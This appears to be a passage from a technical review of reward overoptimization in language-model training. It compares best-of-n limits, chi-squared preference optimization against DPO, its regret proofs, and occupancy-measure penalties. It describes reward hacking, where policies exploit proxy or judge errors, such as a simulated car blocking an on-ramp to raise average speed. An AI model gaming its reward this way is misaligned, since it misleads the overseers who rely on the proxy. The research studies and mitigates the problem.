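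For a more realistic test, they trained small proxy models (44 million parameters) on the choices of a larger reward model, whose scores served as the true reward. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning n reached the peak when true reward rose and then fell, but when true reward fell from the start, the best choice was the reference policy.

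They also tested soft best-of-n, which picks among the n draws at random with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. Its density ratio is also capped at n. In an experiment with 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, they reversed the proxy's ranking of only the top 5%. From about n = 50, well-tuned soft best-of-n scored about 10% higher than best-of-n on their measure of true reward.

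Gui and colleagues instead check whether the highest-scoring outputs are better than average, and limit n if they are not. They tested this on public data with 13 learned reward models, five tasks and 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. All six exceptions were in code generation. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three others, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, any selection reduced accuracy.

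The limit was chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32, and soft selection did about as well. The check predicted where a limit would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this almost as well. The spread of the top scores, which requires no true labels, predicted it worse than chance.

A limit on n also protects against undiscovered defects in the proxy. Gui and colleagues show that if two proxies rank outputs differently only within the top fraction δ of scores, expected true reward under best-of-n differs by at most nδ times the range of true rewards. A defect confined to the top 0.01% of scores can therefore lower expected true reward by at most 0.64% of that range at n = 64. For the same reason, a test at n = 64 can miss a defect that greatly lowers true reward at n = 100,000.

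### Competition between correct and incorrect responses

Where responses are simply right or wrong, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze this contest. If scores in each group are normally distributed, the highest of n scores is roughly the group's mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. The group with the larger standard deviation therefore wins eventually, even if its mean is lower. If correct responses have the higher mean but the smaller spread, the incorrect ones catch up at about

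n\* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for a continuous true reward: if normal errors have their largest variance at the lowest true reward, best-of-n ends up at that lowest value.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. In 71% of cases, correct responses had a higher mean score and incorrect responses had a larger variance. Accuracy didn't necessarily fall in all of these cases, because n\* is extremely sensitive to the gap between the means. One reward model, based on Qwen3-8B, gave correct answers to grade-school math problems a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 2.2, and incorrect answers a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 7.5. These values put n\* at about 125. On a set of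 harder math problems, the same calculation gives about 25,000.

With that reward model, accuracy over all pairs rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192, but on the subset where reward hacking occurred, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Yano and colleagues tried to prevent this decline without using true labels. They fitted two normal distributions to the scores, treated the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct responses, and stopped sampling once n passed the estimated n\*. This raised the final accuracy on the subset to 8.6%, so most of the decline remained. It also used 28% fewer samples and barely changed overall accuracy.

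In robot control, too, best-of-n selection helps slightly on average but occasionally does serious harm. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, used a simulator to choose among a robot policy's candidate actions on 60 simulated tasks, and added controlled errors to the simulator's predictions. Raising n from 1 to 75 increased the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an error-free simulator. But in a soda-handover task, with only ten attempts at each setting, safe completion fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75.

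Filtering out actions that the simulator predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem. With noise in the predicted object positions, the number of unsafe actions that passed the filter and were selected rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. Soft selection raised safe completion by one to four points over best-of-75, depending on the type of error, and no single setting worked best for every type.

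## Chi-squared preference optimization and its guarantee

Best-of-n limits the density ratio when selecting an output. Huang and colleagues' χPO (chi-squared preference optimization) builds a similar limit into training by changing one line of DPO.

### From DPO to χPO

Recall that DPO trains the policy directly on people's comparisons. It treats β log w as an output's implied score and looks for the policy whose implied scores best predict people's choices. If people preferred output y₊ to output y₋, the loss for that comparison is

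−log σ(β log w(y₊) − β log w(y₋)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a Bradley–Terry probability.

This approach needs every w to be positive, which is why Huang and colleagues combine chi-squared with KL. The combined divergence has f(w) = ½(w − 1)² + w log w, and its derivative is the link function

φ(w) = w + log w,

which replaces log w in the loss:

−log σ(clip[βφ(w(y₊)) − βφ(w(y₋))]).

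The clip keeps the difference between −2Rmax and 2Rmax. True rewards range from 0 to Rmax, so they never differ by more than Rmax, and clipping leaves correct scores unchanged while limiting the effect of extreme density ratios.

Suppose β = 0.1 and one output's probability is unchanged from the reference policy. For another output to have an implied score one point higher, DPO must make it about 22,000 times as likely as it was. With the extra w, χPO needs a density ratio of only 8.8, because 8.8 + log 8.8 is about 11. For an output that scores one point lower, the ratios are much more similar, at 0.00005 for DPO and 0.0001 for χPO.

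Solving φ(w) = z for w gives w = W(exp(z)), where W is the Lambert function, defined as the inverse of x · exp(x). The optimal policy under the combined penalty is therefore

w = W(exp((U − c)/β)),

with c chosen so that the weights average to 1. This behaves like an exponential for low scores and grows roughly linearly for high ones.

If U lies between 0 and Rmax, no output's density ratio can exceed 1 + Rmax/β. This follows from averaging the equation U = c + βφ(w) over the reference policy. The average of w is 1 and the average of log w is at most 0, so c is at least −β. Then φ(w) is at most 1 + Rmax/β, and so is w. Under KL alone, the ratio can be as large as about exp(Rmax/β). With Rmax = 1 and β = 0.01, the first limit is 101 and the KL limit is about 3 × 10^43.

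The limit is also 1 + Rmax/β with the chi-squared penalty alone, so the KL term does not contribute to it. Huang and colleagues show that multiplying the KL term by any positive number up to 1 leaves the guarantee essentially unchanged.

### How the penalty cancels the error

Let U be the score that the trained policy implies, and let X = U − V be its error. Comparisons give information only about differences between scores, so let ε² be the mean squared value of X(y) − X(y′) when y and y′ both come from the reference policy. Training on more comparisons makes ε smaller.

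For any policy π, the difference between proxy gain and true gain is the average of X(y) − X(y′) with y drawn from π and y′ from π0. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the average error, from the first section, works for these differences too:

E0[w(y) · |X(y) − X(y′)|] ≤ √E0[w²] · √E0[(X(y) − X(y′))²] = ε√C(π),

where C(π) is the coverage coefficient of π. So the proxy can overstate a policy's true gain by at most ε√C(π).

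The policy being trained might have a very large C(π), and then this limit is useless by itself. But the chi-squared penalty grows with C(π), while the possible error grows only with its square root. Since 2ab ≤ a² + b² for any a and b,

ε√C(π) ≤ βC(π)/2 + ε²/(2β).

The first term on the right equals the chi-squared penalty plus β/2. Once we subtract the penalty, the proxy can overstate any policy's true gain by at most ε²/(2β) + β/2, however far that policy is from the reference. A KL penalty cannot cancel the error this way, because C(π) can be very large while the KL divergence is small.

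In offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, pessimism means lowering the estimated value of each policy by enough to cover the likely error, then choosing the policy with the highest adjusted value. Pessimistic methods usually require an explicit estimate of uncertainty, which is hard to compute for a language model. χPO uses the density ratio instead.

It remains to compare the trained policy with some other policy π′. The trained policy maximizes the penalized objective under its own implied scores, because it satisfies U = βφ(w) by definition. Its penalized proxy gain is therefore at least that of π′. Applying the error bound to both policies gives

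E_π′[V] − E_π̂[V] ≤ ε√C(π′) + (3/2)βC(π′) + ε²/(2β),

where π̂ is the trained policy. The left side is its regret, the true reward it gives up compared with π′. The first term on the right comes from errors in scoring π′, and the second is a bias, since the penalty discourages π̂ from imitating π′ even when the scores are right. The last is the overoptimization error, which grows as β shrinks.

(The factor of 3/2 uses the fact that KL is at most twice the chi-squared divergence as defined here. The proof in the paper leaves out the "twice", which affects only the constants.)

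### The theorem and single-policy coverage

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues combines this argument with a bound on ε. Suppose n comparisons come from pairs of reference outputs, and let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from. Let B be the largest difference between the scores that any of these policies implies for two outputs, and L = log(|Π|/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret against every policy π′ at once is at most a constant times

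B·exp(2Rmax)·√(C(π′)L/n) + βC(π′) + B²·exp(4Rmax)·L/(βn).

With the best β for a given π′, the expression has the same order as its first term, so the regret falls as √(C(π′)/n).

Only the coverage of π′ appears in the bound, which is what "single-policy coverage" means. The guarantees for ordinary methods such as DPO depend on the worst-covered policy they might return, so a single poorly covered policy in Π can weaken the bound. Under Theorem 3.1, such a policy affects the bound only if we choose it as the comparator π′.

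The reference policy has a coverage coefficient of 1, so with enough data, χPO cannot do much worse than it. A policy that picked the best of 64 reference samples by true reward would have a coefficient of about 32, so competing with it would take about 32 times as many comparisons as competing with the reference policy, for the same regret. Competing with a policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gives one time in a million would take a million times as many.

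Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for a method that trains a separate reward model and then maximizes its score under a chi-squared penalty. The method needs no KL term, and its guarantee does not depend on B. However, the penalty must be softened by averaging w/(1 + ηw) instead of w, for a small η, because a few huge ratios could otherwise dominate a penalty estimated from a limited sample of prompts.

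### An example with four outputs

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four outputs. Two of the outputs are so rare that a dataset of n comparisons may easily miss them. The names in the table were added for this report.

| Output | π0 | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

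With probability (1 − 1/n)^(2n), or about 13.5% for large n, neither rare output appears in any comparison. The two reward functions then fit the data equally well, so training may select the wrong one. No method can be expected to find the good output in that case, but a method could still match the policy that always gives the safe output, which has a coverage coefficient of only 2.

Under the wrong reward function, DPO makes the bad output exp(1/(2β))/n times as likely as the safe one, so the bad output is more likely whenever β < 1/(2 log n). χPO keeps the bad output's density ratio below 1 + 1/β, so its probability is at most (1 + 1/β)/(2n). With β = 1/√n, this bound is about 1/(2√n), and the regret is of order 1/√n or less.

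Here are the exact solutions for n = 10,000, where 1/(2 log n) is 0.054. Regret is measured against the safe output.

| β | Probability of bad output, DPO | Regret, DPO | Probability of bad output, χPO | Regret, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0.50 | 25% | 0.125 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.50 | 2.5% | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.24% | 0.0012 |
| 0.054 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.05% | 0.0006 |
| 0.109 | 1.0% | 0.010 | 0.03% | 0.028 |

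χPO also overoptimizes if β is small enough, but it tolerates a much wider range of β. In the summarization experiments covered in the next section, its advantage over DPO was likewise largest at small β.

In the last row, where β = 1/log n (0.109), DPO's regret is about 1/√n, which is the same order as χPO's guarantee and lower than χPO's regret at that β. So this example does not show that DPO fails at every β.

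For that, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which the safe output has a true reward of log 2/(2 log n) and all others have zero. A large β now increases regret, because the policy barely favors the safe output on the second prompt. They prove that when the data don't include the rare outputs, DPO's regret is at least 1/16 for β up to 1/(2 log n) and at least of order 1/log n for larger β. Halving a regret of order 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons, while halving one of order 1/√n requires four times as many. At n = 10,000, the best β gives a regret of about 0.013 for DPO and 0.001 for χPO.

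This is a worst case built separately for each n, since the reward at stake on the second prompt shrinks as n grows, so it does not give a fixed task on which DPO never learns.

The example also reproduces a puzzling behavior seen in practice, where DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its training data. When β is below 1/(2 log n), DPO makes the safe and poor outputs less likely, although they are the only ones in the data, and shifts the probability to an output that appears in no comparison. A common remedy is to add a loss term that rewards the policy for keeping reference outputs likely, but this does not help here because the policies for the two reward functions give that term the same value.

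### How robust is "provably robust"?

Huang and colleagues describe χPO as the first practical, general-purpose offline method with provable robustness to overoptimization. The proof supports this in the sense that, under several assumptions, regret against well-covered policies goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows.

The guarantee requires the true rewards to be bounded, and it weakens exponentially as the bound, Rmax, rises. The number of comparisons needed grows like exp(4Rmax), so going from Rmax = 1 to Rmax = 5 multiplies it by about nine million, even ignoring the effect on B. Rescaling the rewards doesn't avoid this, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes their unit. Under this model, when two outputs differ by five points, people choose the worse one in only 0.7% of comparisons, so it takes many comparisons to tell a five-point gap from a six-point one. Huang and colleagues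 point out that earlier guarantees for this preference model have the same exponential factor.

The constants are large even for small rewards. The appendix gives an explicit bound of 68 · B · exp(2Rmax) · √(C(π′)L/n) for a well-chosen β. In the one-prompt example, with two candidate policies, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible regret, only after 1.9 million comparisons. For a language model with a billion 16-bit parameters, counting every possible setting gives a log|Π| of about 11 billion, far more than the number of comparisons in any preference dataset. The theorem therefore describes how regret scales with coverage and data, but it can't be used to predict how large regret will be for a real model.

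The model must also be able to represent the optimal policy for the combined penalty at the chosen β. A neural network may only approximate that policy, and the theorem does not quantify the resulting loss in performance.

The best β depends on the coverage of the policy we want to match, which we don't know in advance. If we make β proportional to 1/√n, the regret scales as C(π′)/√n instead of √(C(π′)/n). For a coverage coefficient of 100, that is ten times worse. Huang and colleagues prove that some β achieves the better rate for all policies at once, but they know of no way to find it from the data. For long outputs, the coverage coefficient may be extremely large, as a later section explains.

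Finally, the guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a single score. Real preferences can be cyclic, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A natural goal is then a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Theorem 7.1 shows that single-policy coverage is not enough to find one.

The proof uses four outputs. The reference policy produces only outputs 1 and 2, each half the time. People are indifferent between all pairs that do not involve output 4. In one world, output 4 always beats output 2, ties with output 1 and loses to output 3. In the other, it always beats outputs 1 and 3 and ties with output 2. The policy that always gives output 1 is a minimax winner in the first world, and the policy that always gives output 2 is one in the second. Both policies have a coverage coefficient of 2,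 but the data look the same in both worlds. So for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, in at least one of these worlds some opponent beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average.

This can't happen under Bradley–Terry, where a tie between outputs 1 and 2 means they have equal scores and therefore equal chances against output 4. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues propose a version of χPO that trains against its own earlier policies. Its guarantee requires more of the data, which must provide good coverage of some nearly optimal opponent to whatever policy it learns.

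### Results on the regularized objective

Other theoretical work seems to contradict the case against KL. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that single-policy coverage also suffices under a KL penalty, and with a faster rate. The paper's algorithm estimates rewards from a fixed dataset, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate, and applies exponential weights. To come within a gap g of the optimum, it needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(βg), whereas χPO's guarantee requires 1/g². For chi-squared, and for any other f whose second derivative stays above a positive constant, the paper obtains the same rate without a coverage condition or an allowance for uncertainty.

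Zhao and colleagues measure the gap between the learned policy and the best policy in the regularized objective, which is expected true reward minus β times the divergence, rather than in true reward alone. A method can therefore have no gap and still gain almost no true reward. If β is very large, the policy that maximizes the objective is nearly the reference policy, and no data are needed to find it.

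For chi-squared, we can translate one measure into the other. The argument of Zhao and colleagues limits the gap on the regularized objective to

E0[X²]/(2β),

which contains no coverage coefficient because a chi-squared penalty makes the policy respond only weakly to errors on rare outputs. But a policy π′ that we want to match in true reward pays a penalty of β(C(π′) − 1)/2 on the regularized objective, and we have to add this back. The regret in true reward is then at most

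β(C(π′) − 1)/2 + E0[X²]/(2β),

and the best β makes this √((C(π′) − 1) · E0[X²]). Since the mean squared error falls like 1/n, the regret falls like √(C(π′)/n), as in χPO's guarantee. Coverage disappears from the regularized objective only because the objective already charges for it.

The same translation works less well for KL. Matching π′ closely requires a small β, but the coverage condition of Zhao and colleagues applies to the KL-optimal policy at that β, not to π′. That policy's density ratios can reach exp(Rmax/β), which is about 500 million at β = 0.05 and Rmax = 1. Zhao and colleagues also proved that the number of samples must grow in proportion to coverage in the worst case, so a better algorithm could not remove the dependence. In their simulations and in a test on images of handwritten digits, poor coverage slowed learning under KL but made little difference under chi-squared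 once the sample was moderately large.

The allowance for uncertainty also matters because, in the four-output example, it would lower the score of the bad output, which the data never covered, and give the KL policy less reason to choose it. DPO makes no such allowance. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, found a similar failure when the learner observes rewards directly instead of comparisons. If many actions are rarely seen, a method that doesn't adjust its estimates for uncertainty can lose a constant fraction of the achievable value once β is below roughly 1/log n times the length of the task, while a pessimistic method with the same KL penalty does not. So the failure comes from combining a KL penalty with unadjusted estimates, and changing either can fix it. By late 2026, according to *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL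 Regularization* (2026), researchers had proved fast rates under KL for preference learning and games as well.

Wu and colleagues consider online training, in which the algorithm chooses new outputs for people to compare as it learns. For any f that satisfies the barrier condition, they prove that the total regret over T rounds grows only as log T, and that a second algorithm comes within order 1/T of the optimum. They too measure regret on the regularized objective. An online algorithm can also collect comparisons where its estimates are uncertain, so these results do not show which divergence works best with a fixed dataset.

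The bounds from Wu and colleagues are better for some divergences than for others because they depend on two constants. The first is the largest value of 1/(w f″(w)) over all outputs, where w is the density ratio. The second is the largest average of 1/f″(w) under the reference policy over all prompts. Both maxima are also taken over the possible reward functions. Both constants equal 1 for KL and are smaller for KL plus an unhalved chi-squared divergence. Wu and colleagues also found smaller gaps with this combined penalty in simulations with ten possible actions.

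Part of this advantage comes from comparing the penalties at the same β. The combined penalty has f″(1) = 3, so for small departures from the reference policy it acts like KL with three times the β. Its second constant is at most 1/3, but tripling β for KL would reduce the bounds by the same factor, since they are proportional to 1/β. The first constant becomes 1/(1 + 2w), which is close to 1 for any output that the policy has nearly ruled out. At small β, where overoptimization is the main concern, the policy has usually nearly ruled out some outputs, so the improvement in the first constant nearly vanishes.

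## Experiments with chi-squared and other divergences in preference training

The main test of χPO compares it with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. Huang and colleagues started from Pythia-1b, a small language model already fine-tuned on example summaries, and trained it on 92,900 comparisons. GPT-4o then judged each trained model's summaries of 512 posts against those in the dataset. The table shows how often the trained model won, averaged over three random seeds, with standard errors. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the last two columns describe the penalty used for each χPO result.

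| β | Epochs | χPO wins (%) | DPO wins (%) | Order p of χPO's power term | Weight γ of its KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 1.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 1.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.1 |

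At their best settings, χPO and DPO have nearly the same win rate, 56.5% and 55.8%. Each win rate is measured on 512 posts, and the choice of posts alone gives it a standard error of about 2 points. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or β is too small. When β is lowered to 0.005, χPO's win rate falls 4 points below its best, while DPO's falls 41. The experiment therefore mainly shows that χPO tolerates bad settings, and gives little evidence that its best win rate is higher. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values they report differ by a factor of ten.

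They also measured win rates every 250 steps during two epochs of training. DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, while χPO's kept improving and then leveled off. A developer who could recognize DPO's peak and stop there would therefore lose much less by using DPO than the table suggests.

At the same β, χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence than DPO did. A DPO run with a larger β would have stayed closer too, but the experiment includes no β above 0.05, so it can't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength.

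### The penalty behind most of the χPO results

Five of the six χPO results appear to come from a penalty weaker than chi-squared. Large density ratios sometimes made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced the link function w + log w with

w^(p−1) + γ log w,

and searched over p = 1.25 or 2 and γ = 0.1 or 1. (Their appendix searches over values of p − 1 but then lists the chosen values as 1.25 and 2.00, which only makes sense if these are values of p.) Only the two-epoch result at β = 0.05 has p = 2. There χPO beat DPO by 5.8 points.

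The penalty is much weaker at order 1.25 than at order 2. Suppose β = 0.005 and one output's probability is unchanged from the reference policy. For another output to have an implied score one point higher, its density ratio must be about 196 with p = 2 and γ = 1, about 1.6 billion with p = 1.25 and γ = 0.1, and about 7 × 10^86 under DPO. A penalty weaker than chi-squared was therefore enough to prevent DPO's collapse at small β. Order 1.25 also protects less against heavy tails, since it has a finite optimum under Pareto errors only if the tail index is above 5.

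The search covered four link functions for χPO but only one for DPO. If χPO's link function was chosen by win rate on the same 512 posts, some of its advantage comes from that selection.

The theorem behind χPO doesn't strictly apply to this experiment either. It assumes that people compared outputs of the reference policy, but the TL;DR comparisons date from 2020 and Pythia wasn't released until 2023.

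### An independent test on larger models

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) uses χPO as a baseline for its own method, PEPO. PEPO trains several copies of a model on separate parts of the data, using a loss similar to DPO's. To generate text, it gives each next token the lowest probability that any copy assigns to it and then rescales the probabilities, so a token becomes likely only if all the copies agree on it.

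They trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from many different models. Llama-3-70B then judged each trained model's responses to 805 prompts against those of the same model before this training.

| Method | Llama, 8B: wins (%) | Mistral, 7B: wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 87.2 ± 1.2 |
| χPO | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 82.8 ± 1.3 |
| DPO with an added fine-tuning loss | 69.7 ± 1.6 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

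χPO lost to PEPO on both models. It clearly beat DPO with the added loss on Mistral, but on Llama the difference was smaller than the standard error. These errors reflect variation between prompts only, because each method had a single training run.

The table reports each method's best epoch, so it doesn't test how well χPO tolerates long training, which was its main strength on TL;DR. Barla and colleagues also tried several ensemble sizes for PEPO but report only one setting for χPO. The paper plots plain DPO against PEPO but gives no numbers to compare with χPO's.

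Those plots help answer whether a moderately larger β would prevent the decline, which the TL;DR experiment left open. On this dataset, β was 0.1, twice the largest value on TL;DR, but DPO's win rate still rose for a few epochs and then fell on every model. Stopping early was also difficult, because when Barla and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons, they missed the one with the best win rate.

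Because UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, a response can be common in the data but rare under the reference policy. Barla and colleagues tested this in a small example with three actions, whose average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1. The best action makes up 93% of the data. Both χPO and PEPO outperformed DPO when the reference policy matched the data, but χPO failed when the reference policy gave the best action a probability of 0.025%.

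They explain that χPO treats the best action as uncertain because the reference policy rarely takes it. But χPO would fail here even with perfect reward estimates, because at their β of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.5 allows a density ratio of only about 500, which raises the best action's probability to about 12%. A β of 0.0001 would allow nearly 100%, but it would also allow equally large increases for actions with overestimated rewards.

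### Earlier experiments with other divergences

In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared six divergences, ranging from KL to forward KL. Their method does not cover pure chi-squared. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then measured accuracy and diversity. Accuracy is presumably the share of held-out pairs that the trained model ranked as people did. For diversity, they sampled 25 responses per prompt. The last column shows the share of two-word sequences that were distinct.

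| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| Order 0.7 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| Order 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Order 0.3 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

KL had the highest accuracy and the lowest diversity, while forward KL had the lowest accuracy and the highest diversity. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points. KL's accuracy lead over Jensen–Shannon would then be a single pair, but its lead over forward KL is much too large to be noise.

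The experiment doesn't test whether chi-squared, on the other side of KL, would be even more accurate and less diverse. Ranking pairs correctly is also different from producing good outputs.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with PPO on film reviews, using GPT-2-large and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Their method achieved more reward at a given divergence. PPO became unstable when they subtracted the forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty from the reward, which they attribute to the wide range of these penalties. Their formula may also have contributed, because it averages f(w) over the new policy's outputs instead of the reference policy's. For forward KL, this turns the penalty into a bonus for moving away from the reference. If the code followed the formula, the PPO baseline was weaker than it should have been.

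Despite its similar name, *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the KL-optimal policy as the target and varies the divergence that measures the trained model's distance from it. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, every choice of f leads to the same exponentially weighted policy. The choice of f can affect how a limited model approximates that policy, but it does not replace the exponential weights with polynomial ones.

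Their best version used an α-divergence and, with Llama3-8B-Instruct, won up to 45.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, after correction for response length. It may not even be a better approximation, because *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) argues that the simplified loss for pairs of responses does not generally preserve the original optimum.

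### Online reinforcement learning

At larger scale, researchers have mostly moved toward divergences that, unlike chi-squared, penalize rare outputs less than KL does. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries, using automatic checks of the answers as rewards. Such training often makes a model's first attempt more accurate but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Models trained with a KL penalty or no penalty solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training.

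To preserve these abilities, Li and colleagues applied forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalties to problems that the model had already nearly mastered, and no penalty to harder ones. Single-attempt and multiple-attempt accuracy were both higher than with ordinary GRPO. The comparison with GRPO changes both the divergence and the set of penalized problems. It also involves no learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, so it provides little evidence about overoptimization.

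The method takes little compute because it estimates the divergence from responses that the reference policy generated before training. This estimate would work badly for chi-squared. An output that the new policy produces often but the reference policy produces once in a million draws can dominate the chi-squared divergence, and a few stored reference responses would almost never include it. An online chi-squared penalty would have to average w over the new policy's own outputs.

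*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) includes chi-squared in an online algorithm that increases the divergence between responses with above-average rewards and the rest, so this isn't a test of chi-squared as a penalty for deviating from the reference policy.

The remaining online evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' ten-action simulations. Both KL plus chi-squared and KL plus forward KL had smaller gaps on the regularized objective than KL alone. The KL plus forward KL penalty grows no faster than KL at large density ratios, so its advantage can't come from stronger protection against rare outputs.

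### Error tails, judges and model size

None of these experiments controls the tail of the reward error. DPO and χPO have no separate reward model, and their datasets contain judgments from people or GPT-4 but no true reward, so the error can't be calculated. DPO's decline on TL;DR could come from poor coverage alone. The experiments therefore don't test the prediction that chi-squared preserves true gain under Pareto errors with an index above 2. A direct test would start from a known true reward, add errors with a chosen tail, and tune β separately for each penalty.

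Most of the win rates also depend on a language model judge, which is itself a proxy. If a trained model learned to produce something the judge overrates, its win rate would rise even if its responses were no better. This is a bigger concern for differences of a few points between methods than for DPO's fall to 0.5%.

The largest models in published comparisons of χPO appear to have 8 billion parameters. Barla and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model with PEPO, but included χPO only in their comparisons on smaller models. Larger models might generalize better from the same preference data and need less protection, or they might exploit errors in the data more effectively and need more.

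## Chi-squared penalties on the states an agent visits

The preference-training experiments treated each response as a single decision. An agent that drives a car or doses insulin makes many decisions, and each one affects the situations it faces next. For such agents, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a chi-squared penalty on how often a policy visits each state, instead of on the actions it chooses.

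The occupancy measure of a policy π gives the share of time it spends in each state s taking each action a:

μπ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Eπ[Σt γ^t · 1{s_t = s, a_t = a}].

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to 1. The policy's discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the average reward over μπ. State–action pairs can therefore replace outputs in the earlier formulas, with w as the ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the reference policy's. However, an agent cannot choose w freely, because the environment determines which states follow from its actions.

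### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

Suppose an agent starts in a safe state, and at each step the reference policy has a 0.1% chance of moving to a dangerous state that it can't leave. With γ = 0.999, the reference policy spends half its discounted time in the dangerous state. A new policy with a 0.2% chance spends two thirds of its discounted time there, although the KL divergence between the two policies' actions in the safe state is only 0.0004. The chi-squared divergence between their occupancy measures is about 0.06. If we divide both chances and 1 − γ by ten, the KL divergence falls to 0.00004, but the chi-squared divergence and the share of time each policy spends in the dangerous state stay the same.

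Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that action penalties offer no general guarantee. For any f-divergence between action distributions, and any increasing function of it, they found an environment where some policy improves the penalized objective while true reward falls. Penalizing actions and penalizing visited states are equivalent when a language model answers a single prompt, because the whole response counts as one action. They expect the difference to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

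Applying the penalty to states does not repair KL itself. As Kwa and colleagues noted, their heavy-tail result also holds for occupancy measures.

### A proxy whose correlation breaks down

Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward function an r-correlated proxy if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the state–action pairs that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulation, for example, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. The two are correlated in ordinary driving, but a car optimized for the proxy stops on an on-ramp forever, so highway traffic moves fast while the cars behind it wait.

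This definition of hacking is narrower than that of overoptimization. In the earlier example with independent Pareto errors, the chi-squared policy overoptimizes but never does worse than the reference policy, so it never counts as hacking.

A learned reward model fits the definition if it is accurate on reference behavior. If its mean squared error on that behavior is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε.

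### The lower bound on true gain

Let D be the chi-squared divergence without the factor of one half, E0[(w − 1)²]. Standardize both rewards by subtracting their reference averages and dividing by their reference standard deviations, σU and σV, and call the results u and v. We can then write

u = r·v + e,

where the remainder e has mean zero, is uncorrelated with v, and has variance 1 − r².

Let Gu and Gv be the proxy gain and true gain in standard deviations. Averaging the equation over the new policy gives Gu = r·Gv + E0[we]. Since e averages zero under the reference policy, E0[we] equals E0[(w − 1)e], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this to √D · √(1 − r²). Therefore

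Gv ≥ (Gu − √((1 − r²)D)) / r.

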